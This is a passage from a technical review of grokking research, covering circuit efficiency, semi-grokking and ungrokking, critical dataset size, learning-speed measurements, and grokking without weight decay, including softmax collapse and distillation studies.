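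Theorem D.4 describes the best division of strength between circuits, and a network that later finds a solution with a lower norm was not at the best division before. Ten million epochs of nearly constant accuracy before the plateau ended were therefore not enough to show that training had settled. The six runs that were at a middling level when training stopped may not have settled either. Varma and colleagues guess that many of them would have grokked fully with more time, and that many of the runs that never generalized would have done so at least partly.

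The plateaus also bear on the older disagreement between Shah and Pope. Shah thought semi-grokking would be hard to explain if, as Pope proposed, many shallow mechanisms merge step by step into general ones. But a run that improves in several steps looks rather like progress through intermediate mechanisms. Varma and colleagues can reply that the successive circuits all follow the same trigonometric rule and differ only in efficiency, perhaps because they use different frequencies. They did not check this for the run with 1,532 pairs, but comparing the network's frequencies before and after the jump would be a fairly direct test.

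Semi-grokking probably occurs only on simple tasks. Varma told Filan that it requires two clearly distinct families of circuits with almost the same efficiency and nothing useful in between, and that training must also find the generalizing family in time. Realistic tasks usually allow many partial solutions. Varma and colleagues ran the experiment only on modular addition, but they see the ungrokking results on other tasks as some evidence that semi-grokking would occur on those tasks too.

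### Two thresholds for one task

If the critical dataset size were a fixed property of the task, it should not matter whether a network approaches it with the rule or without. With enough training, both kinds of run should reach the same accuracy at the same dataset size. They did not:

| | Ungrokking | Training from scratch |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | Trained on the full table | Random |
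| Dataset sizes | 390 to 1,494 | 1,500 to 2,050 |
| Number of runs | 70 | 200 |
| Size at which accuracy was about 0.7 | 800 to 1,000 | About 2,000 |
| Accuracy as the dataset grows | Rises smoothly | No smooth pattern |

A network that has already learned the rule can keep much of its accuracy when trained further on less than half the data that another network needed to reach the same accuracy from scratch. Because of this difference, Varma and colleagues consider the idea of a critical dataset size oversimplified.

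The gap may exist because training on the full table produces a better generalizing circuit than training on 2,000 pairs. If the threshold is proportional to the square of the generalizing circuit's norm, as in the earlier illustration, a threshold 2 to 2.5 times as high would require a norm about 40% to 60% larger. Varma and colleagues found that networks initialized from the full-table solution always ended with a lower training loss than networks initialized at random. Training from scratch had therefore missed better solutions, at least on the small datasets they compared.

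Unfinished training may also account for part of the gap between the two estimates. Stopping an ungrokking run while its accuracy is still falling makes the threshold look lower than it is, and stopping a run from scratch while its accuracy is still rising makes the threshold look higher.

The figure of 2,000 also comes from a single run, in an experiment designed to produce outliers. That run was at about 0.7 accuracy with roughly 2,000 pairs, while another run with only 1,532 pairs eventually reached full accuracy, even though both started from random weights. The comparison clearly shows that there is no single threshold for all runs, but it gives only a rough idea of how much the starting point matters.

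Networks trained on identical data can differ in whether they grok. *An Exploratory Replica-Overlap Probe of the Grokking Transition* (2026) trained 16 networks on each of three training sets, which contained 25%, 30% and 40% of the examples. All 48 networks memorized their training data, but none grokked at 25%, 11 did at 30% and all 16 did at 40%. The networks at 30% shared a training set, so the choice of examples cannot explain why five of them failed. Differences in starting weights are the likely cause. However, the five may only have needed more training. The successful runs at 30% took between about 29,000 and 38,000 epochs, compared with an average of 9,900 at 40%, and the study's preregistered plan did not allow selected runs to continue.

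### Replications and later uses

As of October 2026, no other group appears to have published a direct replication of either experiment. The evidence for semi-grokking therefore comes from 200 runs by one team on one task. Ungrokking has broader support because it appeared on several tasks, but those results come from the same team and the same type of network. Shah expected larger networks to behave similarly, except possibly for semi-grokking. He guessed that a strong engineer could get first results on questions like this within two weeks. He and his colleagues did not plan to continue the work.

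Later papers mostly cite the two effects or borrow the idea of a threshold. Singh and colleagues describe both effects in their review of earlier research but test neither. Their critical size is about 25% of the table, below which networks failed to generalize in runs of at most 30,000 epochs. *Critical Data Size of Language Models from a Grokking Perspective* (2024) also relies on limited runs, of a few thousand steps. A critical size measured this way differs from the size at which two circuits are equally efficient, as the run that reached full accuracy with 12% of the table shows. *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) is about making networks forget chosen data, which involves removing examples but does not test the theory's predictions.

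Singh and colleagues add some evidence that what a network can learn from a given dataset depends on what it has learned before, as in the comparison between ungrokking and training from scratch. They took a network that had grokked a task with one modulus and continued training it with another. It generalized quickly and without the usual delay, evidently because it had already learned one version of the rule.

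The later result closest to ungrokking comes from language models. In *Natural Ungrokking*, Li and Sreedhar (2026) trained small transformers with 11.5 million parameters on ordinary text and tracked how well they followed a simple pronoun rule. After a girl's name, as in "Sue cried because", the next pronoun should be "she". One model trained on web text followed this rule on 94% of unseen test items by step 925 but on almost none by step 3,500, although the training data had not changed. It still did well on items with boys' names, where the rule matches the model's general tendency to predict "he".

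Li and Sreedhar conclude that the rule lost a competition with this preference. In the two runs on web text where their measure was valid, the model's preference switched from "she" to "he" within 100 steps of the drop in accuracy. The outcome depended on how often the text supported the rule. The rule survived in all nine runs on TinyStories, a collection of simple stories that often support it, but never met their criterion for survival on web text.

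Li and Sreedhar also edited the stories to weaken the rule. Replacing every "she" that supported it with "he" destroyed the rule in all three seeds, but replacing about 44% of them did not. These edits add evidence against the rule, so they are closer to catastrophic forgetting than to the removal of arithmetic pairs. The unedited web runs are closer to ungrokking because the model abandoned a rule that its data still supported. But the rule competed with another general pattern rather than a memorized table, and Li and Sreedhar did not measure whether that pattern needed less parameter norm. When they added supporting examples to the web text, at up to three times their density in TinyStories, no run recovered the rule in a way that passed their controls.

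## Learning speed and training budget

Varma and colleagues' run with 1,532 training pairs needed 18 million epochs to reach full accuracy. Efficiency can explain which solution such a run reaches, but not why it takes so long. In the two-circuit simulation, generalization came late only because the modelers gave the generalizing circuit a small starting value, so the slow start needs a separate explanation.

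### Circuits made of several parts

Adam Jermyn and Buck Shlegeris suggested in 2022 that gradient descent learns a circuit slowly when its parts are useful only in combination. Varma and colleagues based the learning rule in their simulation on this idea. For example, the circuit for modular addition has to place the numbers on circles, combine the rotations and read off the answer. Until the output weights use the circles, better circles barely reduce the training loss, so gradient descent barely improves them. It also barely improves the output weights until the circles have formed.

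The simplest case has two parts. Suppose a network must learn to output the number *a* and produces it as a product of two weights, *w* = *uv*. If the loss is ½(*a* − *uv*)², gradient descent changes the weights at the rates

$$\frac{du}{dt}=v\,(a-uv),\qquad \frac{dv}{dt}=u\,(a-uv)$$

where *t* is the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate. Each weight grows in proportion to the other one. If both start at the same small value, the product follows

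$$\frac{dw}{dt}=2w\,(a-w)$$

This is the equation of an S-shaped curve. The product grows exponentially at first, but from such a low level that hardly anything seems to happen, and it levels off near *a*. Starting from $w_0$, it reaches half of its target at

$$t=\frac{1}{2a}\,\ln\!\left(\frac{a}{w_0}-1\right)$$

With a target of 1 and both weights starting at 0.01, this takes 4.6 units of time. Halfway through that period the product is 100 times as large as at the start, but it is still only 0.01. A single weight behaves quite differently, because it moves fastest at the beginning, when the error is largest. More parts make the wait much longer:

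| Number of weights multiplied together, each starting at 0.01 | Time to reach half the target |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 4.6 |
| 3 | 99 |
| 4 | 5,000 |

Hidden exponential growth fits what Nanda and colleagues measured, a generalizing circuit that develops for thousands of epochs before test accuracy improves.

Memorization can slow the generalizing circuit further. In the two-circuit simulation, both circuits give the same logits on the training data, so the same slope of the cross-entropy drives the growth of both. That slope is about 0.99 at the start of training, but about 0.064 when only the memorizing circuit is present, at its best strength of 7.4. By fitting the training data first, the memorizing circuit removes about 94% of the slope that drives the generalizing circuit's growth.

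None of this explains what starts the growth. If both weights are exactly zero, their product stays at zero, and if they are small, the waiting time depends on how small. It is also unclear why the memorizing circuit, which passes through the same layers, does not start just as slowly. Perhaps random starting weights already supply features good enough for a lookup table but not for the trigonometric rule. Jermyn and Shlegeris saw something similar when they learned a 100 by 100 table of numbers as a sum of products. The early plateau was long when the target consisted of a few products and disappeared when it consisted of 100, because with that many, some random starting direction is always close to a useful one.

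That result held for plain gradient descent, but when Jermyn switched to Adam, the algorithm from which AdamW derives, the plateau came back even with 100 products. Adam rescales its updates, so a small gradient doesn't necessarily produce a small step. He agreed that this breaks the theoretical argument, although most of the other curves looked much the same. Since most grokking experiments use AdamW, the two-weight calculation is at best a rough guide to them. Varma and colleagues list why generalization is slow as an open question. They expect that large starting weights are the cause in tasks such as image recognition, but think arithmetic must have a different cause.

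### Timing memorization and generalization

Even without knowing the cause, one can measure the speeds. In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, Yiding Song and Hanming Ye trained two-layer transformers on modular division for the ten primes from 97 to 139, with half of all pairs as training data. They varied the size of the network through its width, the number of values with which it represents each symbol. For each prime and width they measured two times, usually with ten seeds:

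- **Memorization time** is the number of epochs until the network gets 99% of a set of random examples right. This set has as many examples as the division training set.
- **Generalization time** is the number of epochs until it gets 99% of the unseen division pairs right.

Memorization time turned out to depend almost entirely on how full the network is. Song and Ye first estimated capacity by training small networks on random answers and recording the largest amount of information each one stored, which came to about 0.785 bits per weight. Let *f* be the information in the training answers divided by the capacity of the network. Across all primes and widths, memorization then took roughly

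$$12.1\,e^{11.1 f}$$

epochs. A network that needs 10% of its capacity memorizes in about 37 epochs, and one that needs 40% takes about 1,000.

Generalization also gets faster in larger networks, but by much less. According to the curves that Song and Ye fitted, doubling a network from 125,000 to 250,000 weights at the prime 113 shortens generalization by a factor of 2.2 and memorization by a factor of about 30. The two times therefore cross at some network size, which gives three regimes:

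| Network size | Result |
|---|---|
| Very small | Neither training nor test accuracy gets high within 5,000 epochs |
| Medium | Generalization is faster than memorization, and there is no delay |
| Large | Memorization is faster, and the network groks |

Song and Ye used the crossing to predict the network size at which grokking begins. They defined this onset as the smallest network in which all ten seeds reached 99% training accuracy before 98% test accuracy. Over the ten primes, the predicted and observed onsets had a rank correlation of 0.988, but grokking typically began in networks 32% smaller than predicted.

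A larger prime means a larger training set, which should raise both the crossing and the onset, so a high rank correlation between them is easy to get. Song and Ye tested for this and found that the crossing predicted the onset better than either the prime or capacity alone. This is good evidence that the measured speeds matter, but it rests on ten data points. The generalization times and the onsets also come from the same training runs, which makes the test less independent.

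The delays near the onset are far shorter than those in the original reports of grokking, and a delay of one epoch counts. Song and Ye retrained 24 combinations of prime and width, and in most of them the shortest delay across seeds was five epochs or less. Delays this short are sensitive to how accuracy is measured. Song and Ye recorded training accuracy during each epoch, while dropout switched off some neurons. Measuring it after the epoch without dropout gave memorization times 2 to 14 times shorter, which would move the crossing toward smaller networks.

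### The predicted limit near 168

Larger primes have larger training sets, which take longer to memorize, while the fitted generalization time falls slightly as the prime grows. The range of network sizes in which memorization is faster than generalization should therefore shrink and eventually disappear. Song and Ye extended their curves beyond the fitted primes and calculated that the range would disappear when the prime reached about 168, with a 95% interval from 149 to 193. Above that limit, no network should grok consistently, whatever its size.

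The range shrank as predicted, but it did not close at 168. At the primes 173, 181 and 191, all ten seeds still showed a delay at five network sizes. At 193, 197 and 199, there was no such size. The predicted closing point was therefore too low by about 20 to 25, which is about as much error as the interval allows for.

Even at the prime 199, 30 of 190 runs still grokked (generalized after memorizing), including seven of the ten seeds at one width. The limit concerns networks that grok with every seed, which is a harder standard to meet with more seeds. When Song and Ye counted only five seeds per network size, the classification changed in 76 of 1,736 cases.

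They also repeated the comparison under other training settings, with mixed success. The test requires locating both the crossing and the onset, and often one of them could not be found, for instance because some smaller networks had not finished learning within 5,000 epochs.

| Setting varied | Cases where both could be located | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Scale of the starting weights | 5 of 15 | Inconclusive |
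| Number of layers | 2 | Inconclusive |
| Learning rate | 6 of 25 | Correct order, but four cases share one learning rate |
| Weight decay | 19 of 42 | Rank correlation 0.81, with a changing offset |

The weight decay results are the most relevant to circuit efficiency but also the least clear. At a weight decay of 0.01, the onset was typically 78% below the crossing, compared with 30% in the one usable case at the standard setting of 1. The crossing no longer predicted the onset better than the prime and the weight decay alone did. Song and Ye conclude that numerical predictions must be recalibrated for each training set-up.

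### Small networks and the third ingredient

Varma and colleagues' third ingredient for grokking was that the generalizing circuit grows more slowly than the memorizing one. Without this difference, generalization in their simulation was no longer delayed. Song and Ye's medium-sized networks seem to show the same effect in real transformers. Some of them had more than enough estimated capacity to store every training answer but still generalized without delay, because memorizing would have taken longer.

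This supports the third ingredient, but it also shows that slow generalization depends on the network's width and not only on the task of modular arithmetic. A wide network groks on the same training pairs from which a narrower one generalizes without delay. The generalizing circuit forms faster in the wide network than in the narrower one. It forms after the memorizing circuit there only because memorization has sped up far more.

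The experiment does not directly test efficiency. Song and Ye did not compare parameter norms, and they stopped each run once both accuracies had reached 99%. A network that learns the rule first would have looked the same in their data whether or not the rule was the more efficient solution. Their generalization times also do not measure the generalizing circuit alone, because the network can memorize in the meantime, as they acknowledge. In the two-circuit model, early memorization weakens the training signal to the generalizing circuit. If transformers behave similarly, fast memorization causes some of the generalization time in wide networks, and the two measured times are not independent.

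### Network size and dataset size together

Song and Ye kept the training fraction at one half in their main experiment. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Unified View of Grokking, Double Descent and Emergent Abilities*, varied both the dataset and the network and built their account directly on circuit efficiency. They trained one-layer transformers on addition modulo 113. In their picture, two quantities change with the size of the network. Memorization capacity goes up and the critical dataset size goes down, which leaves four possible outcomes:

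| Size of the training set | Behavior of the network | Name used by Huang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Above capacity | Memorizes some examples, then learns the rule and improves on training and test data together | Progression |
| Between the critical size and capacity | Memorizes everything and generalizes later | Grokking |
| Near the critical size | Memorizes everything and later generalizes in part | Semi-grokking |
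| Below both | Only memorizes | Ungrokking |

The last name is misleading, because these networks start from random weights and have no generalization to lose.

In progression, unlike in grokking, a network generalizes without first memorizing all its training data. A network of width 8 cannot store 3,000 training pairs, so its loss stays high until it learns the rule, and cross-entropy alone is enough to favor generalization. Huang and colleagues found that the parameter norm rose as such networks began to generalize. At width 64, with the same number of pairs, the network memorized first, and the norm fell when it later switched to generalizing. The theory predicts this difference, because efficiency determines which of two circuits prevails only when both can fit the training data.

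The exact size at which small networks stop generalizing early is less clear. Huang and colleagues place the dividing line at capacity, but Song and Ye saw immediate generalization in networks well above the estimated capacity threshold. Learning speed probably explains the discrepancy, since a network that could store all its training answers may still find the rule before it has done so.

This account also predicts that larger networks can do worse. With 2,600 training pairs, average test accuracy first rose with width, fell to zero between widths 24 and 40, and then rose again. With 4,000 or 5,000 pairs, it only rose. Huang and colleagues reasoned that a harder rule would raise the critical size and make the drop in accuracy larger, and they tested this with (*a* + *b*)² modulo 113. With 3,000 pairs, accuracy at width 24 fell to zero, which had not happened with ordinary addition. The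 result matched their prediction but does not show that parameter norm is the cause, since a harder rule may also take longer to learn.

Huang and colleagues found a related effect when they added subtraction problems with random answers, which can only be memorized, to the training data. Networks then learned the addition rule only at about 1,570 times the size that sufficed without these problems. They suggest that a network needs capacity left over after storing the random answers to learn the rule.

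They put the critical size, where average final accuracy was nearly perfect, at about 4,000 pairs for width 32 and 3,000 for width 64, or 31% and 23% of the table. They also show a run that stopped at middling accuracy, so a second team has observed semi-grokking in addition to Varma and colleagues, who did 200 runs. Their broader claim, that semi-grokking extends over about 1,000 pairs at every width, is harder to assess because it comes from averages over 11 seeds, and an average of 50% can mean either that every network got half of the answers right or that half of the networks generalized and the others did not.

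### A power law for the time to generalize

Song and Ye mostly varied one training setting at a time. In *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*, Anish Kataria varied several together. He trained networks without attention on addition modulo 113 and division modulo 97, in 384 combinations of task, width, training fraction, learning rate and weight decay. In 28 of them training broke down. Of the 356 runs that finished, 297 reached 95% test accuracy within 150,000 steps, and he counts all of these as grokked, although in some the delay after memorization was negligible. The number of steps *T* they needed followed approximately

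$$T\propto D^{-2.04}\,\alpha^{-0.64}$$

where *D* is the fraction of the table used for training and α is the weight decay. Doubling the training data made generalization about four times as fast, and doubling weight decay made it about 1.6 times as fast. Width had only a small effect, with an exponent of −0.27, and learning rate one of −0.50. Together, the four factors accounted for 73% of the variation in the logarithm of the time.

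As Varma and colleagues expected, stronger weight decay speeds up generalization. The power law for data is harder to reconcile with their theory, because it gives a finite time for every dataset, however small, whereas under the theory a network should never generalize below the critical size. There is also direct evidence that the time rises much faster as the dataset shrinks. Power and colleagues trained transformers to compose permutations of five objects. When the training data made up 25% to 30% of the table, removing one more percentage point increased the median time by 40% to 50%. Kataria's formula gives an increase of 7% for the step from 30% to 29%, and its exponent would have to be about 10 instead of 2 to match the measurements. Power and colleagues call the increase exponential, while Varma and colleagues, referring to the same graph, call it super-exponential.

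The two findings are compatible, because Kataria's smallest training fraction was 30%. His four fractions were 30%, 50%, 70% and 97%, and over this range a power law can look almost the same as a curve that goes to infinity. As an illustration, take a time proportional to $(D-0.1)^{-1.6}$, which becomes infinite at 10% of the table:

| Training fraction | Relative time, power law | Relative time, curve with a threshold at 10% |
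|---|---|---|
| 97% | 1 | 1 |
| 70% | 1.9 | 1.8 |
| 50% | 3.9 | 3.5 |
| 30% | 11 | 11 |
| 20% | 25 | 32 |
| 12% | 71 | 420 |
| 10% | 103 | Never generalizes |

The curves differ by at most about 10% over the range that Kataria measured, far less than the typical error of his predictions, which was a factor of 1.4 to 1.6. They separate only below 30% of the table. The run with 1,532 pairs, or 12% of the table, took 3,000 times as long as Varma and colleagues' ordinary grokking run. Under the power law, training on 12% of the table should take only about 76 times as long, even compared with training on the full table. The 1,532-pair run was a single, hand-picked one on a different kind of network, but a gap this large is unlikely to be an accident.

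Kataria's results show some signs of the steeper rise. Weight decay had a larger effect when there was little data, so the slowest combinations were slower than a simple power law predicts. The main fit also leaves out the 59 runs that had not generalized after 150,000 steps, which tends to make the dependence on data look weaker than it is. A second analysis that included these runs found effects in the same directions but did not establish the shape of the curve below 30%. The exponent of 2.04 is therefore a fair summary for large training fractions, but not near the threshold.

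### Thresholds within a training budget

Learning slows down so much on small datasets that an experiment with a fixed number of steps finds a boundary even if there is no critical dataset size. The critical size depends on the state training would settle into if it went on long enough, but most experiments report the smallest dataset on which a network generalizes before the researchers stop training. This budget threshold depends on everything that affects learning speed, and it falls as the training budget grows.

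In the first paper on grokking, Power and colleagues found that final accuracy stayed at 100% over a range of dataset sizes, but the training time needed to reach it rose steeply as the dataset shrank. They had to raise the training budget from 100,000 steps to 500,000 to measure this trend on small datasets.

Solving Kataria's formula for *D* gives an idea of how a budget threshold moves. If *T* is now the number of steps allowed, then

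$$D_{\text{budget}}\propto \alpha^{-0.31}\,T^{-0.49}$$

Ten times as much weight decay would halve the smallest training fraction at which the network generalizes within the training budget, and ten times as many steps would cut it to about a third. The shifts would be smaller near the critical size, where the time to generalize depends more steeply on the amount of data. The formula does not include a critical size, so a boundary that moves with weight decay does not contradict the prediction that weight decay leaves the critical size unchanged.

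This applies to the best-known report of such a shift, in which Power and colleagues found that weight decay more than halved the data a network needed to generalize. They measured this after 100,000 training steps. The result shows that weight decay speeds up generalization on small datasets, but it doesn't show whether the networks without weight decay would have caught up with more training.

Kataria goes further and proposes a critical weight decay of about 1, below which generalization is "structurally suppressed" however long training lasts. Nearly all of his combinations generalized at a weight decay of 1 or more, while fewer than 60% did at 0.1. But a good half of the runs at 0.1 still generalized, which contradicts the claim that generalization is suppressed there. For one combination, all five seeds generalized, after about 13,000 steps on average. By his formula, lowering weight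 decay from 1 to 0.1 makes a run take 4.4 times as long to generalize, which would push many slow runs past the limit of 150,000 steps. The step limit alone could therefore produce the boundary he saw. Continuing the unfinished runs for a few million steps would be a simple test.

Singh and colleagues' estimate of about 25% of the table has the same weakness, because it comes from runs of at most 30,000 epochs. Varma and colleagues' 12% run lasted hundreds of times longer. Huang and colleagues' sizes of 23% and 31% are also well above 12%, so they too probably depend at least in part on the training budget. If so, the decline with width may mean that wider networks learn the rule faster, rather than that their generalizing circuits are more efficient relative to memorization. Longer training would help to distinguish these explanations, because the decline should shrink if it comes from speed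 but persist if it comes from efficiency.

The ungrokking runs by Varma and colleagues are better evidence about the critical size, because the generalizing circuit has already formed when the runs start. The final accuracy of these runs hardly depended on weight decay.

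## Counterexamples: generalization without weight decay or with rising norm

The theory of circuit efficiency predicts that any positive amount of weight decay, however small, eventually leads to the same outcome. It makes no prediction for networks trained without weight decay. Such networks can still grok, and Power and colleagues used no weight decay in their million-step division run. Varma and colleagues call the reliance on weight decay the biggest limitation of their explanation, which they accept is incomplete. They add that grokking without weight decay is slower and often much harder to produce.

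### Grokking with no penalty on the weights

Without weight decay, the two-circuit simulation cannot grok. The cross-entropy loss pushes equally hard on both circuits, so the generalizing circuit, which starts slowly, stays 40,000 times weaker however long training lasts. Efficiency makes no difference without the weight penalty, because only that penalty depends on a circuit's norm.

Thilak and Littwin (2022), in *The Slingshot Mechanism*, linked grokking without explicit regularization to instability. They saw stable and unstable phases alternate very late in training with Adam and similar algorithms, and the norm of the last layer's weights rose and fell in the same cycle. Without explicit regularization, grokking happened almost exclusively at the start of these cycles, called slingshots, and did not occur without them. A sudden jump in the weights might explain how a network leaves a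 memorizing solution, but not why it then learns the rule instead of another way of memorizing.

Varma and colleagues reply that at least one other effect probably favors the generalizing circuit too. They propose implicit regularization, the tendency of a training algorithm to reach some solutions rather than others without an explicit penalty. They suggest that the speed of the transition depends on the sum of this effect and weight decay. Weaker weight decay would then slow grokking, but grokking could still occur without any.

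The reply is hard to refute as it stands, because it does not say how strong the second effect is or where it comes from. Taken literally, it can be tested. Suppose that the time to generalize, *T*, is inversely proportional to the total pressure toward the generalizing circuit:

$$T\propto\frac{1}{\alpha+r}$$

Here α is the weight decay and *r* stands for everything else that favors the generalizing circuit. Plotting 1/*T* against α should give a straight line with a positive intercept. If the line passes through the origin, there is no second effect. The test needs runs long enough for the network to grok at very small α, and *r* may not stay constant during training.

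### How gradient descent could favor the cheaper circuit

Kaifeng Lyu and Jian Li's theorem, discussed earlier, gives a reason to expect such an effect. It implies that gradient descent without weight decay can still move the proportions among the weights toward a solution with low norm for its margin. A small calculation illustrates what this could mean for two competing circuits, though it does not model any real network.

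Suppose that each circuit keeps its shape and that gradient descent changes only the length $\rho_i$ of its weight vector. By the power law used earlier, its strength is $w_i=(\rho_i/P_i)^{\kappa}$. If *g* is the slope of the cross-entropy, which is the same for both circuits, then

$$\frac{d\rho_i}{dt}=g\,\kappa\,\frac{\rho_i^{\kappa-1}}{P_i^{\kappa}}$$

At equal length, the circuit with the smaller $P_i$ grows faster. For κ below 2, solving the equation shows that either circuit's head start gradually stops mattering, and the ratio of their strengths approaches the one that minimizes the loss under weight decay. With the values from the simulation, that ratio is again 8 to 1 in favor of the generalizing circuit.

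Getting there takes very long, however. Suppose the memorizing circuit has already reached a strength of 7.4 when the generalizing circuit starts to grow from almost nothing:

| | At the start | When the circuits are equally strong |
|---|---|---|
| Strength of the memorizing circuit | 7.4 | 11.4 |
| Strength of the generalizing circuit | Almost 0 | 11.4 |
| Parameter norm of the network | 10.6 | 17.0 |
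| Slope of the cross-entropy | 0.064 | 0.000000014 |

In the two-circuit model, test accuracy jumps when the generalizing circuit becomes stronger than the memorizing one. By then the slope that drives all growth has fallen by a factor of about 4.6 million, so plain gradient descent would barely change the weights. The norm has risen by 60%, and the memorizing circuit has also grown, since nothing shrinks it. Efficiency can therefore favor the generalizing circuit even if the network's norm never falls.

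If κ is above 2, the head start can decide the outcome. At κ = 3, the memorizing circuit stays ahead permanently if it starts more than 64 times as strong as the generalizing one. The failed predictions described earlier suggest that real circuits may not follow the power law at all. In his interview with Filan, Varma said that implicit regularization seems to favor circuits similar to those favored by a squared weight penalty, though probably with some interesting differences.

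### Rounding errors that stop training

The two circuits in this example become equally strong only when the correct logit is 22.8 higher than the others. But 32-bit arithmetic already rounds the loss to zero at a margin of about 16.6, because the exponential of the correct logit is then so large that adding the others to it changes nothing. Beyond that margin, the gradient for the correct logit is zero. Prieto and colleagues call this softmax collapse and argue that it prevents many networks from grokking without weight decay.

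In "Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability", Prieto et al. trained networks with two hidden layers on addition modulo 113 without weight decay. On larger training sets, test accuracy rose at first, then stopped when softmax collapse set in. It rose higher when they computed the softmax with 64-bit numbers. When they trained on 40% of the addition table, the collapse came before test accuracy improved. To check that the loss of gradient from correct answers was the cause, they removed that gradient at epoch 6,000 from a network partway through generalizing. Its progress stopped in much the same way.

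They then changed the loss instead of adding weight decay. Their replacement for softmax, StableMax, uses the function

$$s(x)=\begin{cases}x+1 & \text{if } x\ge 0\\[4pt] \dfrac{1}{1-x} & \text{if } x<0\end{cases}$$

in place of the exponential, so very large logits no longer drown out the rest. In the example above, with all wrong logits at zero, the slope of the loss would fall by a factor of only 3.2 instead of 4.6 million. With StableMax, networks grokked on three common tasks without weight decay while their parameter norm rose substantially. On modular addition, the output weights were concentrated on a few frequencies, as they are in networks trained with weight decay. The finished circuit is therefore probably of the same kind, although Prieto and colleagues describe this evidence as superficial.

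This fits Varma and colleagues' reply quite well. If gradient descent slowly favors low-norm solutions by itself, limited precision cuts the process short and a better-behaved loss allows it to continue. Prieto and colleagues themselves connect this to Lyu and Li's theorem. Rounding might also explain slingshots. When many gradients become zero, Adam's estimate of their usual size shrinks, so the next nonzero gradient can cause a huge step, which may free the network from the collapse. Prieto and colleagues offer this only as a possibility, but Nanda and colleagues provide some support for it, since they found that slingshots can disappear with 64-bit numbers.

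Unlike Varma and colleagues, Prieto and colleagues think weight decay mainly prevents rounding errors and counteracts the tendency to scale up all the logits. To test the claim about scaling, they removed from every gradient the component that points along the current weights. In a transformer learning subtraction modulo 113, plain gradient descent with this change reached 100% test accuracy within 400 steps, without a memorization phase first. On addition, AdamW with the same change also beat the best weight decay setting they tried.

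This experiment supports the efficiency explanation more than it may seem to. With plain gradient descent, steps at right angles to the weights barely change the parameter norm. If the norm is nearly fixed, the network cannot lower its loss by scaling up its weights, so it has to get larger margins from the same norm. In the two-circuit model, a network with a norm of 10.6 reaches a total strength of 7.4 if it only memorizes and 17.8 with the best mixture of circuits. Removing the scaling component may speed up grokking because it leaves only the updates that improve efficiency. This is a conjecture, since Prieto and colleagues did not measure the efficiency of the circuits.

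The rounding-error account explains why training stalls and why generalization comes late, but not why further training should lead to the rule. It also has trouble with ungrokking, since preventing rounding errors does not explain why a network that has already learned the rule would return to memorizing. Something must still make training favor one solution over the other, and parameter norm is one candidate.

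The choice of loss function also matters. Prieto and colleagues think that earlier studies found grokking without regularization in shallow networks because they used squared error, which does not keep falling as logits grow. In their tests, networks with more than one hidden layer did not generalize in the same settings, so preventing unlimited logit growth is not always enough for generalization.

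### A student with a teacher

The most direct challenge to the role of parameter norm comes from Singh and colleagues' distillation study, cited above for its example of ordinary forgetting. They trained a one-layer transformer, the teacher, on 35% of the table for modulus 113 until it grokked, then trained a new network, the student, on modulus 107. The student's loss combined the usual loss for correct answers, computed with StableMax, and a penalty for differing from the teacher's output probabilities. They compared Adam without weight decay to AdamW with a weight decay of 1.

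| Share of the table for modulus 107 | Teacher | Adam, no weight decay | AdamW, weight decay of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | No | No grokking in 15,000 iterations | Groks |
| 30% | Yes | Generalizes quickly | Generalizes quickly |
| 20% | No | No grokking in 30,000 iterations | No grokking in 30,000 iterations |
| 20% | Yes | Generalizes | Generalizes better |

The students trained with Adam generalized even though their norm rose throughout. Singh and colleagues conclude that neither weight decay nor a falling norm is fundamental to grokking, and present this as evidence against the theory of circuit efficiency. The runs refute the claim that the norm must fall during generalization, but efficiency is a comparison of norms at equal logits. As the calculation above shows, if the logits rise enough, an efficient circuit can take over even while the total norm rises.

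Large logits are expected here because these students had no weight penalty and used a loss that keeps rewarding larger logits long after softmax would have stopped. Singh and colleagues do not report logit sizes, so it is unclear whether the norm per unit of logit rose or fell. They also note that the generalizing networks ended training with larger norms than they started with. However, the theory compares generalizing circuits with memorizing ones, not with random starting weights.

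The published norm curves cover only students trained with a teacher. According to the paper, distillation removes the delayed transition, so some of these networks may never have had a memorizing phase. If so, they didn't switch between circuits, and efficiency has no switch to explain. A fairer test would train networks without weight decay, some on random answers and others on correct ones, then compare their norms at equal logits, as Varma and colleagues did with weight decay.

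The teacher also changes the training target from a single correct answer to a probability for every answer. Memorizing all of these probabilities probably takes more norm than memorizing single answers. If the rule can produce them with less norm than memorization needs, the critical dataset size should fall. The theory is therefore compatible with generalization from 20% of the table.

How the teacher helps is less clear, because it learned a different modulus. For numbers below 107, the two moduli give the same answer on about half of all pairs, those whose sum is below 107. Singh and colleagues also took the teacher's probabilities at the operator symbol rather than at the answer position, because they wanted to pass on a general representation of addition instead of the answers for one modulus.

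None of this explains the students that generalized with Adam alone, which the original theory does not cover because they had no weight decay. Implicit regularization may have favored the rule, or the teacher may have made the rule quicker to learn than the lookup table, as it was in the medium-sized networks that generalized without delay. In the second case, the students would generalize even if training did not favor one finished circuit over the other, because they would learn the rule first and nothing would then push them away from it.

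The runs without a teacher also complicate a second claim in the paper, that weight decay mainly mitigates rounding errors. StableMax already deals with those errors in the softmax, but when the networks were trained on 30% of the table, only the one with weight decay grokked within 15,000 iterations. Weight decay must therefore have had some other effect, at least speeding up learning.

### Other costs than parameter norm

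If weight decay works by penalizing certain solutions, other penalties should work as well. *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters* (Notsawo, Dumas and Rabusseau, 2025) tested two of them on addition modulo 97, with 40% of the addition table as training data. One was the L1 norm, the sum of the absolute values of the weights, which favors solutions with many zeros. The other was the nuclear norm, the sum of a matrix's singular values, which favors matrices built from a few simple patterns. Networks grokked under either penalty. In the L1 runs, the Euclidean norm of the parameters increased while the network generalized.

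They also prove a general result about the delay. Under certain conditions on the loss near the starting weights, gradient descent with a small penalty first fits the training data while staying close to where it began. The penalty then slowly moves the weights toward the cheapest solution, which takes a number of steps proportional to

$$\frac{1}{\eta\,\beta}$$

where η is the learning rate and β the strength of the penalty. If the cheapest solution is also the one that generalizes, this is the delay in grokking. Halving either quantity doubles it. Kataria's measured exponents for AdamW, −0.50 for learning rate and −0.64 for weight decay, are weaker than the −1 in this formula, but they describe the total time to generalize under a different algorithm.

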